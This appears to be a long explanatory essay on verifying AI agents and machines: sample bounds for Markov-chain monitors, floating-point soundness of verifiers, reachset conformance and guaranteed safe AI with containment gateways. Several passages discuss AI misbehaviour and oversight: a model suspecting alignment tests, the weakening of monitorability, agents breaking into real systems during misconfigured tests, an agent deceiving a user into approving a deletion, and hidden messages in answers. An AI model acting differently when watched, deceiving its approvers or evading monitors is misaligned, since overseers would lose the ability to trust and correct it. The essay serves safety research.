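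n ≥ (1.1B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2|S|/δ) × [1/4 − (|1/2 − r| − 2ε/3)²].

Here ε is the permitted error, δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and |S| the number of abstract states. The estimated probability of a transition out of the state is r, and the condition must hold for every such transition. The amplification factor B limits how much an error in one transition can be magnified in the final probability.

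Take four facts, and so 16 states, with an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%. Suppose each state has two equally likely successors and errors do not grow at all, so B is 1. The four factors are then 1.21, 800, 6.46 and 0.249, and their product is about 1,560 visits to each state. More facts give the following figures:

| Facts | Abstract states | Visits to each state | Visits in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
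| 4 | 16 | 1,560 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,720 | 55,000 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,220 | 570,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 2.6 million |

The visits needed per state rise slowly with the number of states, which enters the formula only through a logarithm. The total number of visits rises fast because each state needs its own. A state that occurs once in a thousand steps would take 1.56 million steps to observe 1,560 times, and the states just before an accident are often rare.

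In its main text, ProbGuard states the formula using only the transition whose probability is furthest from one half. This can set the required number of visits too low when a state has more than two successors. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the transition that requires the most visits, as above.

An error of 0.05 is also large compared with the risks that matter in many applications. If the computed risk is zero, the true risk could still be 5%. Reducing the permitted error to 0.0001 would require 250,000 times as many visits, or about 390 million to each of the 16 states.

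All these figures assume that B is 1, which is the best case. Suppose a car's state is read every tenth of a second. From its current state, the car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in a collision at the next reading and the same chance of having arrived safely. Otherwise its state stays the same. The eventual risk of a collision is 50%. If the chance of a collision at each reading were really 2 in 100,000, the eventual risk would be 67%. An error of 0.00001 in one transition probability therefore changes the eventual risk by 0.17, nearly 17,000 times as much.

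Apollo's driving showed a similar pattern. The car stayed in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Since the formula squares B, even the lower value multiplies the required visits by 10¹⁴. Transitions this lopsided would need only about 200 visits per state without this factor, but with it, each state of a 16-state model needs 2 × 10¹⁶ visits, or about 65 million years of driving.

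In the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481. Wang and colleagues calculate that certification with a permitted error of 0.1 would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces. They used 30 in every test, including those with cars. They say they chose this small number to find out whether the warnings would be useful with realistic amounts of data. The drop in unsafe behaviour is therefore an experimental result, and the probabilities that triggered the interventions have no PAC guarantee.

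For driving they use a weaker guarantee, based on raw proportions, that covers only the property being monitored. It takes between 185 and 1,016 traces. The lower figure is exactly the number Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate a probability to within 0.1 by counting runs, without a Markov chain. As the cooking example showed, the chain and the count give the same probability at the start of a run. But monitoring requires the risk at the current state, and the precision of that estimate depends on how many runs passed through the state. With 30 runs in total, counting determines a probability only to within about 0.25.

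### Two histories in one state

The sample formula also assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain, so that the future depends only on the present abstract state. If this assumption is false, collecting more data will not fix the problem.

In one version of the cooking example, half of the agent's 20 absences were quick trips to fetch an ingredient, and the other half were errands that began when someone asked the agent to do something else. Both violations happened on errands. A third fact, "a new request is waiting", was true just before each errand and became false once the agent set off. The abstract state was therefore the same during both kinds of absence: stove on, agent not in the kitchen, no request waiting.

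The estimated chain still gives a 12.2% risk whenever the agent is away, but the true risk is 2.4% on a trip for an ingredient and 22% on an errand. A monitor that intervenes at risks above 15% will never react to an errand, and one that intervenes at risks above 10% will interrupt every harmless trip for an ingredient. With more traces, the estimate converges to 12.2%, so the formula would eventually certify an error below 0.05 even though the estimate is off by nearly 0.1 in both cases. Wang and colleagues call the Markov assumption a primary threat to their results and state that the PAC guarantee doesn't cover an inadequate choice of facts.

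One remedy is to add the missing history to the state as an extra fact, such as whether the agent left because of a request, but each added fact can double the number of states. Another remedy is to let the next state depend on the last two abstract states. This turns 16 states into as many as 256 pairs and, by the table above, raises the total number of visits needed from 25,000 to 570,000. Coarser facts need fewer traces but merge more histories, so greater precision again takes more computation and data.

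If nobody had recorded the waiting request, the problem would be invisible in the abstract traces, because both kinds of absence would follow the same earlier state. The abstract states would form a Markov chain, and 12.2% would be the correct average over all absences but wrong for each kind. A language model agent has much hidden history of this sort, because its next action can depend on anything in its prompt, including a remark from forty steps earlier.

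Markov chains also don't track how long a state has lasted. If a green traffic light is an abstract state with a 99.9% chance of staying green at each reading, the model gives it the same chance of changing after one second as after ninety, although real lights have timers. ProbGuard's countdown tracks the deadline in the traffic rule, but it doesn't add to the chain any record of how long the light has been green.

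### Checking the assumption

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that tests whether a set of traces fits a Markov chain. It groups similar steps into abstract states and fits a chain in which every run ends in success or failure. The program accepts the chain only if the chain passes two checks. The first uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. The second uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards better fit and penalizes extra parameters, to compare the chain with a second-order model, in which the next state depends on the last two states.

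The researchers tested this on synthetic data from known processes. The program accepted all 30 sets of 300 traces generated by a true Markov chain. Of 15 sets generated by a second-order process, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected none, while the Akaike criterion rejected all. A chain can therefore predict finishing times well even when its transitions are wrong, just as the cooking chain gave the right risk for the start of a run but the wrong one for an errand.

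Passing both checks is limited evidence. The first uses only successful runs, so it ignores when failures happen, which is what a safety monitor has to predict. The second tests for dependence on only one extra past state and may miss dependence on anything earlier. Neither can detect much with few traces, because almost any model is compatible with 30 runs.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* offers another diagnostic, which needs repeated runs but no abstract states. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time. If every run is an independent draw from one chain, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If the agent instead always succeeds on the easy half of its tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the other half, the average is still 70%, but the chance of five successes in a row on the same task is 51%. A large gap between the observed and predicted figures means that the runs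 share some condition that the chain leaves out, such as the difficulty of the task.

In its main test, TraceToChain fitted Markov chains to half of the traces from seven simulated agent frameworks and predicted the other half. For every limit up to 50 steps, the predicted share of runs that succeeded within the limit differed from the observed share by at most 0.053. But the researchers had generated all of these traces from Markov chains with some noise added, and they say the test does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains. They left tests on traces from established coding and customer service benchmarks to future work because the program needs consistent descriptions of each step.

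### Certifying outcomes without a model

An engineer who only wants to know how often an agent fails does not need a Markov chain. They can run the agent on randomly drawn test cases, count the failures and compute a confidence interval. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however complicated the agent is and however much it remembers. If each run had 30 steps spread evenly over the states and B were 1, a Markov chain with four facts might need about 830 runs, and one with ten facts would need 87,000.

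*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for tests of this kind. A Lumos program describes a distribution of situations, draws independent samples from it, sends each to the model under test and passes the answers to a judge, which may be a simple text comparison or another language model. It usually reports a Clopper-Pearson interval, the range of true success rates for which the observed number of successes would not be surprisingly high or low.

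In one set of tests, models that accept both images and text answered questions about simulated driving scenes. Qwen2-VL had to say whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. It was right 83.2% of the time in clear weather (interval 78% to 88%) and 6% of the time in heavy rain (interval 3% to 10%). Chaudhary and colleagues give the sample size as 200, but no whole number of answers out of 200 makes 83.2%. A sample of 250 would fit both percentages and both intervals.

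The results also show that such a certificate may not hold for a different distribution. Another model, Llava, was correct about whether the car had to stop in 19% to 30% of clear scenes and 58% to 71% of rainy ones, so an interval for one kind of weather would have been badly wrong for the other.

The statistics are valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that every tool start each run afresh, with no stored replies, and that its behaviour stay fixed throughout. An agent that keeps notes or works in a mailbox it has already changed breaks this condition unless someone resets the notes and mailbox between runs. The interval describes the judge's verdicts, so the certificate does not account for any kind of harm the judge overlooks.

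Direct certification gives one number for the whole run. It cannot provide warnings during a run or estimate the effect of a change, such as a new fallback tool, without new tests. A Markov chain can do both to the extent that its assumptions hold. Neither method helps much with very rare failures. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million.

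Sampling can also be combined with proof. To test whether models would reveal private email addresses, Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 prompts at random for each of ten specifications. For each prompt, they used Beaver, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the total probability of replies that keep the address private, so they sampled the prompts but not the replies. On average, the bounds for a small version of Qwen-3 were 52% to 76%. When they instead drew one reply per prompt, using the model's default settings for choosing words, the interval was 94% to 99%. Beaver's bounds include unlikely replies, which the default settings make even rarer.

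## Whether the verified model matches the deployed system

The third premise of a safety proof is that the reference model includes the deployed system. This premise can fail even when engineers know every weight of a network, because proofs usually use exact real numbers, while deployed programs compute with rounded ones. A physical machine also has friction, wear and sensor noise that its equations leave out. An AI agent can change after testing, and it may act differently during a test than in deployment.

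### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Double precision uses 64 bits per number and can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. Just above that it skips the odd numbers, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³.

The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ therefore depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

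| Order | After the first step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 2⁵³, after rounding | 0 |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

With everyday numbers, the order of addition changes the result only slightly. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while starting with 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6. Precision also affects the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives the exact answer, 1, in double precision but 0 in single precision, which uses 32 bits.

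Every unit in a neural network adds up many weighted inputs. Graphics processors split this work among parallel processes, and the order in which they combine the partial sums depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The order can also vary at random between runs.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce under the precision, rounding and orders of addition that its hardware and software allow.

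Verifiers also compute in floating point, and careful ones round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. This makes them sound in theory but not always in practice, as the three-number sum shows. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ first and then adds 1 gets 1 for both bounds. A deployed program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 first outputs 0, which is outside those bounds. If the verifier used the program's order, it would enclose 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and its final bounds of 0 and 2 would cover both results.

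Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier performs operations in the same order as the program. If the program may use any order, a verifier that picks one order can miss some of the possible outputs. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still model the exact network instead of the deployed one.

Researchers tested eight well-known verifiers on versions of a digit classifier altered to behave differently in different computing environments. One version classified 98% of test digits correctly in double precision and 0.1% in single precision. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 98% on the same graphics processor when the batch size increased from 1 to 10. None of the verifiers was practically sound, and each missed the altered behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of network tested.

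These results show that an attacker can mislead the verifiers, but they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found failures in networks nobody had tampered with. They produced images that standard software misclassified, although a verifier had declared the surrounding region safe. The images were so close to the network's decision boundary that rounding errors could change the classification. Such inputs probably seldom arise by chance, but an attacker can search for them.

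### The cost of covering every order

A verifier that uses interval bounds to cover all possible orders needs to find the orders that give the smallest and largest outputs. There are 3 ways to add three numbers two at a time, but more than 34 million ways to add ten, and a network's units often have hundreds of inputs. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the smallest output. They suspect that the search is NP-hard, and a closely related problem is known to be. If they are right, no known algorithm can do the search quickly in every case.

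However, a verifier can be practically sound without finding the worst order, because textbook error analysis gives a limit that holds for every order. When a computer adds n numbers, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single. For a unit that adds 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 100, the limit in single precision is about 0.006. An engineer could add this limit to the certified error bound, but the bound would then be less precise. For the three-number sum, the limit is about 4, so the verifier would report a range from −3 to 5 when only 0 and 1 can occur.

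The extra error is small compared with the bounds of around 0.1 in earlier sections, but later layers can amplify it. The limit also assumes that the engineer knows the precision and the method of calculation. Jia and Rinard note that the Winograd method, a fast way to compute some layers of image networks, produces larger numerical errors than the usual methods.

Another remedy is to keep the runtime constant, so that the deployed program always uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations, and to make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues consider such strong assumptions necessary because verification would otherwise require a prohibitive amount of computation. The resulting proof applies only to that runtime, so a new software library or a different batch size may require another proof.

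Quantised networks avoid much of the problem by computing with whole numbers. If the program stores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as 1, 2 and 3 tenths, they add up to 6 tenths in any order, as long as no intermediate result is too large to store. Jia and Rinard recommend such networks as one solution. Because quantisation changes the weights, the engineer has to verify the quantised network itself or bound its difference from the original.

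One can also verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this for networks written in C, using the exact behaviour of floating-point numbers. The approach works in principle, but existing tools cannot yet handle the scale required, and half of those tested gave some wrong verdicts.

### When two opposite answers both count as correct

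Rounding also affects how people check verifiers against each other. In the annual neural network verification competition, a tool that claims a violation has to supply an input that causes it. To allow for rounding, earlier editions accepted inputs that met the conditions only to within a fixed tolerance.

Suppose a network outputs its input x unchanged, x may range from 0 to 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.00005. The property holds because the output is never more than 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, a tool could submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample. This input is outside the permitted range but within the tolerance, and its output violates the property. The judges would have to accept both this answer and a correct proof that no violation exists, because the tolerance has in effect changed the problem.

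The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the property's input conditions exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that the judges then run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and tools that claimed to have proved the property receive a penalty.

If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the judges record the counterexample as "correct with tolerance", as with x = 1 in the example. The tool gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that proved the property, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points.

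The reference software rounds its results too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may pass on one implementation and fail on another. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible, but it may still not hold on every machine that runs the network.

### Reachset conformance

Researchers have only measurements of a physical machine, not an exact function to compare the model with, so they compare the outputs that the machine and the model can produce at each moment. A test case specifies a starting state and a sequence of commands. The machine may respond differently each time the same test is run, because of disturbances and small differences in the starting state.

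Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if

Yₖ(machine) ⊆ Yₖ(model) for every test case and every time step k,

where Yₖ is the set of all outputs possible at step k. They describe this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the machine.

Every safety proof about the model holds for the machine only if the model's set of possible outputs at each step includes every output the machine can produce. This condition is sufficient because the safety check would then find any bad output the machine can reach. It is also necessary. Suppose the machine can produce some output y at step k and the model cannot. If y at step k is the only bad outcome, the model passes the check even though the machine is unsafe. A model with even one missing output therefore gives a false proof for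 some safety property, though its proof for a particular list of bad states may still be true if the missing outputs are harmless.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, November 2026) shows that reachset conformance is weaker than requiring the model to include every run of the real system. In its example, a disturbance moves a resting pendulum to an angle of either a or −a, where it stays for the next step. The model's reachable set contains both angles at both steps, so a real pendulum that swung from a to −a would conform, although the model has no such run. Verifying the model can therefore show which angles the real pendulum avoids at a given step, but not that it never changes sides.

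Stricter conformance relations transfer more properties from the model to the deployed system. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each complete sequence of outputs, and simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the internal states as well. Both generally require a model with more uncertainty, and simulation conformance also needs measurements of the machine's full state.

### What measurements can establish

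One measurement outside the model's reachable set is enough to refute conformance, but no finite number of measurements can prove it, because the next run may produce an output not seen before.

In a conformance test, the computed set must not be too large, whereas in a safety proof it must not be too small. Suppose a model can reach outputs up to 0.60, but loose software reports a limit of 0.65. A measurement of 0.62 from the machine would seem to fit the model, although the model cannot produce it. If the engineer later used tighter software for the safety proof, that software might exclude 0.62 and prove something false about the machine.

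Lützow and Althoff require the safety proof to use the same reachability algorithm as the conformance test, or one that over-approximates more. The method in the November pendulum paper tests measurements against a set that lies within what the model can reach, so any measurement that passes must be a possible output of the model.

### Adding uncertainty until the data fit

When a measurement doesn't fit the model, engineers can add uncertainty until it does. They insert disturbance terms with adjustable limits into ordinary equations. They then use a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently, to find the limits that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement.

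Suppose a machine roughly follows the rule "next x = 0.5x + d" from the first section. Three test runs from x = 1.0 give next states of 0.47, 0.52 and 0.55, so the model lets d range from −0.05 to 0.05. A fourth run gives 0.62, which widens the range to ±0.12. If the safety property is that x must be below 0.2 after ten steps, it holds in the original model, where the highest possible state is 0.10. It cannot be proved with the wider range, which allows states as high as 0.24.

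If the machine really reached 0.62, the first model did not include that value, and the proof was unreliable. If a faulty sensor caused the reading, the engineer has lost a valid proof. The linear program cannot distinguish these cases because it requires the model to cover every measurement.

Improving the equations can reduce the uncertainty the model needs, but more complicated equations usually take longer to analyse. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) faced this trade-off with robot arms that hit a hard surface. They used linear equations with one mode for free movement and another for contact, and added uncertainty within the modes and to the switch between them.

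The other November paper, *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a car brake on a test bench. The team recorded eight braking runs from the equivalent of 100 kilometres per hour, at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. They fitted the uncertainty to six runs, and the resulting reachable sets also contained the other two.

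Those two successes are weak evidence. With six uncertainty limits and six runs, the paper's formula guarantees an average probability of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%, that a new run will fit. Raising this to 95% would take 119 runs. Lützow and colleagues say practically useful guarantees would require considerably more tests, with more varied conditions and commands. By the pendulum paper's calculation, 500 runs of its simpler system are enough to cover at least 95% of new runs with very high confidence.

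Like the earlier sampling guarantees, these probabilities apply only to runs drawn in the same way as the tests. They may differ in everyday use if engineers chose the tests to push the machine to its limits.

### When the system changes

The brake team then doubled the pressure controller's proportional gain and recorded a ninth run. Pressure built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the measurements left the old model's reachable sets. To cover the new run, the software raised the limits on one pressure uncertainty from 1.30 to 1.71 and on the torque error from 0.27 to 0.73. The equations stayed the same, so the team didn't have to build a new model, but the updated one was less precise.

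Until engineers measure the changed machine, they can only widen the limits by a margin based on experience. Lützow and colleagues state that the statistical guarantee does not hold again until engineers have taken enough new measurements.

Modelling each part separately can reduce retesting. If a machine has three parts and each comes in four versions, there are 64 possible machines to test but only 12 part versions to model. The brake paper proves that conformant models of the parts form a conformant model of the whole. The combined model is usually looser than one fitted to the whole machine, because it has to allow for the worst case of each part at once.

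The pendulum example shows why some of this looseness is unavoidable. Suppose a second device measures how far the pendulum moves between the two steps. A real pendulum that swings from a to −a moves by 2a, but in every run of the pendulum model it moves by 0. To include the real movement, the combined model has to pass the device every combination of values from the two reachable sets, including sequences that the pendulum model cannot produce.

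### Updates to AI agents

An agent built on a language model can change much more often than a brake. Its developer may replace the language model, reword the system prompt (the standing instructions given before each task) or connect a new tool. After any such change, the agent may choose different actions in the same situation, even if the product keeps its name. If both versions were small networks, an engineer could certify a bound on the difference between them. No current method does this for large language models.

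Suppose engineers estimate a Markov chain from 1,000 runs of a customer service agent that cannot issue refunds. The chain assigns refunds a probability of zero. If the developer then adds a refund tool, that estimate is wrong, and more traces from the old agent would not correct it. Smoothing would not help either if the expert's list of possible transitions leaves out refunds.

A new system prompt causes a less visible problem, because the states and actions may stay the same while their probabilities change. The engineers could add a margin, as the brake team would before taking new measurements. But the physics of the brake limits the effect of doubling a controller setting, and nobody has a comparable limit for a new sentence in a prompt.

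The engineers can retest after every change. The previous section gave 738 runs as enough to estimate one agent's failure rate to within 0.05, so testing all 60 combinations of three language models, four prompts and five sets of tools would take 44,280 runs. Testing the parts separately would require a model that covers the language model's responses to any prompt and any tool output, and the only such models are so loose that they allow almost any response.

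Rounding can make even an unchanged agent behave differently. A language model picks each word by calculating scores for the possible next words. When two scores are almost equal, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding and therefore the word it picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Since the order can depend on the batch size, the agent's actions may depend on how busy the server is. A statistical test accounts for this only if the test runs cover the same range of conditions as normal use.

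### Agents that may recognise a test

Engineers can measure how a test bench differs from a road. A test scenario for a language model agent may contain signs that it is a test, such as an artificial company name or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule, and the agent may act differently when it detects them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

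The figure is a reason to doubt that traces from such tests represent normal use. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a violation. If the runs are independent and representative, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 0.3% of runs. But if in 960 of those runs the agent considered that it might be in a test, only 40 show how it behaves when it does not. Those 40 runs can only rule out failure rates above about 7% with the same confidence. Even that bound may not apply to normal use, because the 40 runs may have involved different kinds of task from the rest.

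A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. The figure also does not measure how often the model has the same suspicion in normal use. If it were equally suspicious there, suspicion alone would not make the test traces unrepresentative. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the model's actions on similar tasks with and without signs of a test, which would be difficult if almost every test prompted the suspicion.

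An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is hidden history of the kind that the cooking agent's Markov chain missed. Engineers could record this suspicion as another fact if the agent reliably wrote it down, but an agent might suspect a test without mentioning it.

Records from normal use avoid this problem, and engineers can check them against the model while the agent works. If the agent takes an action that the model rules out, it does not conform to the model, just as a machine does not conform if a measurement falls outside the reachable set. AISI describes a common arrangement in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it causes harm. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report on the same work, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible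 are weakening, some faster than expected.

Engineers can also restore inclusion by using a much looser model of the agent. If a separate program rejects every payment above $100, they can model the agent as able to attempt any payment at any time. The model then includes the agent's payments whatever its prompt says and whether or not it suspects a test, as long as the program works and the agent cannot get around it. But the model also allows a $100 payment at every opportunity, so proving that total spending stays within a budget would probably require a further limit on the number of payments.

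## Modelling the world and defining harm

Even if a safety proof is sound and its model includes everything the deployed agent does, the agent can still cause a harm that nobody listed among the bad states. The fourth premise, that the bad states and the proof's assumptions capture the harm that matters, is meant to rule this out. A collision is a fairly clear bad state for a car, but for an agent that deletes files, pays bills or gives advice, someone has to model part of an office, a bank or a person's life and decide which outcomes count as harm.

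### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with three components:

- A world model describes what can follow from each action. For every state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the agent will observe.
- A safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to an agent in a given world model, such as the probability that a certain harm occurs.
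- A verifier computes, bounds or estimates this number. The system passes if the result lies within a permitted range, which society should ideally choose by public deliberation.

Suppose an agent deletes a file after copying it to a backup disk. The world model gives the disk a 1% to 2% chance of failing before anyone needs the file, but gives no probability that the user kept another copy. The verifier therefore has to assume that the user didn't, which puts the risk of losing the file at no more than 2%. The agent passes if the permitted risk is 5%, but if it is 1%, the agent fails even if this user always keeps a second copy.

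The proposal treats people the same way. An accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible to build, so the world model can instead allow each person a range of behaviours. The verifier then has to check the specification for every behaviour in that range.

The world model should over-approximate where feasible, but it need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the agent works. In the example, it has to describe the disk and the copies but not the contents of the file.

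Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also expect a world model to be easier to understand than the agent in many domains, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Developers could reuse the model and the specification for later AI systems, which would spread the work of building them across those systems.

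The proposal uses a simple bound to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone still has to establish ε, and an agent that searches widely for ways to finish its task may often reach situations that the modellers did not foresee.

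### An agent that may do anything

The coarsest sound abstraction of an agent assumes that the agent may take any action its interface allows, at any time, as with the payment agent in the previous section. Inclusion then holds without any study of the network, provided the interface is complete, meaning the agent has no other way to affect the world. This abstraction requires a specification to hold for every possible agent, much as the highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models requires it to hold in every possible world.

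*Containment Verification* (2026) turns this idea into a theorem. It treats the AI as an oracle that can return any value (havoc semantics) and verifies the containment layer, the ordinary software that carries out the AI's requests. The theorem's main conditions are that the layer's code refines an abstract policy, so that it never does anything the policy forbids, and that all effects pass through the layer. Every modelled effect then satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses. The researchers applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework for building agents, and checked the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

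In a small example of such a proof, an office agent has three tools, which let it read files, delete files and send messages to its user. A gateway program carries out each request. It deletes a file only if the file is in the "drafts" folder, and only after copying it to a backup that the agent cannot reach. The property to prove is that every original file is either still in its place or in the backup.

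The property holds at the start because every file is in its place. Reading a file or sending a message changes no files, and the gateway makes a copy before each deletion. No action can therefore make the property false, so it holds after any number of actions. The proof has one case for each tool, regardless of the network's size. The developer can replace the language model or reword its prompt without repeating the proof, but a new tool requires a new case.

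The same abstraction cannot prove everything an employer might want:

| Property | Provable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes only files in "drafts" | yes | the gateway checks the folder |
| Every deleted file has a backup copy | yes | the gateway copies the file first |
| The agent deletes at most 20 files a day | yes, with a counter | the gateway can refuse the 21st request |
| The agent deletes only drafts that the user no longer needs | no | the gateway cannot check what the user needs |
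| The agent tidies the folder by Friday | no | an agent that may do anything may also do nothing |
| The agent's messages are honest | no | the agent may send any text, including false text |

In the payment example, a gateway can keep total spending within a $500 budget by adding up the payments and refusing any that would take the total above it.

Asking the user to confirm each deletion would also make it provable that the user approved every deletion. But the agent writes the approval request. If it writes that a newer version exists when none does, the user may approve deleting a draft they need, and the proved property still holds.

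Honest advice is hard to cover for the same reason. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on facts about the reader's life. A rule against advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Some answers are easier to cover because a program can check them. If the agent's task is to find the prime factors of a number, the gateway can test that each factor is prime and that their product equals the number, and reject a wrong answer whichever agent produced it.

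Even a checked answer can carry a hidden message if the agent has several correct answers to choose from. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the system also be required to prove that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This remedy would rarely work for advice, which can usually be worded correctly in more than one way.

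The abstraction can also be too coarse to prove a property that holds in practice. If the abstract agent can type anything, it can type the administrator's password at the first attempt. A real agent would almost certainly never guess a long random password, but the abstraction has no probabilities, so the proof fails. Engineers can add the assumption that the agent types only passwords it has seen. The proof may then succeed, but inclusion depends on whether the password appears in a log file or another document that the agent can read.

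### Assumptions about the environment

With the any-action abstraction, engineers don't have to model the network, but the proof depends more on the model of everything else. The file example assumes that the backup works and that nobody else changes a file while the gateway handles it. If a colleague saves new work between the gateway copying a draft and deleting the original, that work is lost. A shortcut in "drafts" could also point to a contract stored elsewhere, and a gateway that checks only the shortcut's location might delete the contract. An agent could cause either loss without any unusual ability.

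A false assumption about the environment can also turn a harmless exercise into an attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

The gap between model and environment disappears if the environment is itself a program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) uses one readable program as both the world an agent acts in and the model it plans with. This makes it possible to check the program's coherence directly instead of inferring it from a network's predictions. The paper restricts the method to domains that can be specified completely, which excludes most work that involves people.

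### Can anyone model people and bodies?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues, much as Fetzer did, that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

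Living things are much harder to model. Dickson considers a proposal to verify that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, and argues that a precise prediction would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The initial state would also be hard to measure. A scan of one millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so at that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes.

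Ammann replies that a sound over-approximation need not be exact. To prove that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, the proof does not require simulating the body.

This responds to the demand for a whole-body simulation, but it also narrows the property. Dickson notes that someone could use a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a check on viral entry would not cover. The check would also need a proved error bound on each calculation of how two proteins interact. Ammann says the full plan is too hard for current capabilities.

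Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary experience, outside extreme settings such as black holes, and that engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved. Another reader objected that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use approximations suited to one application, fit them to measurements and add generous safety margins to cover what these miss. Both points can be true, because a complete theory of particles does not provide a certified bound on the error of a simpler model of water or steel.

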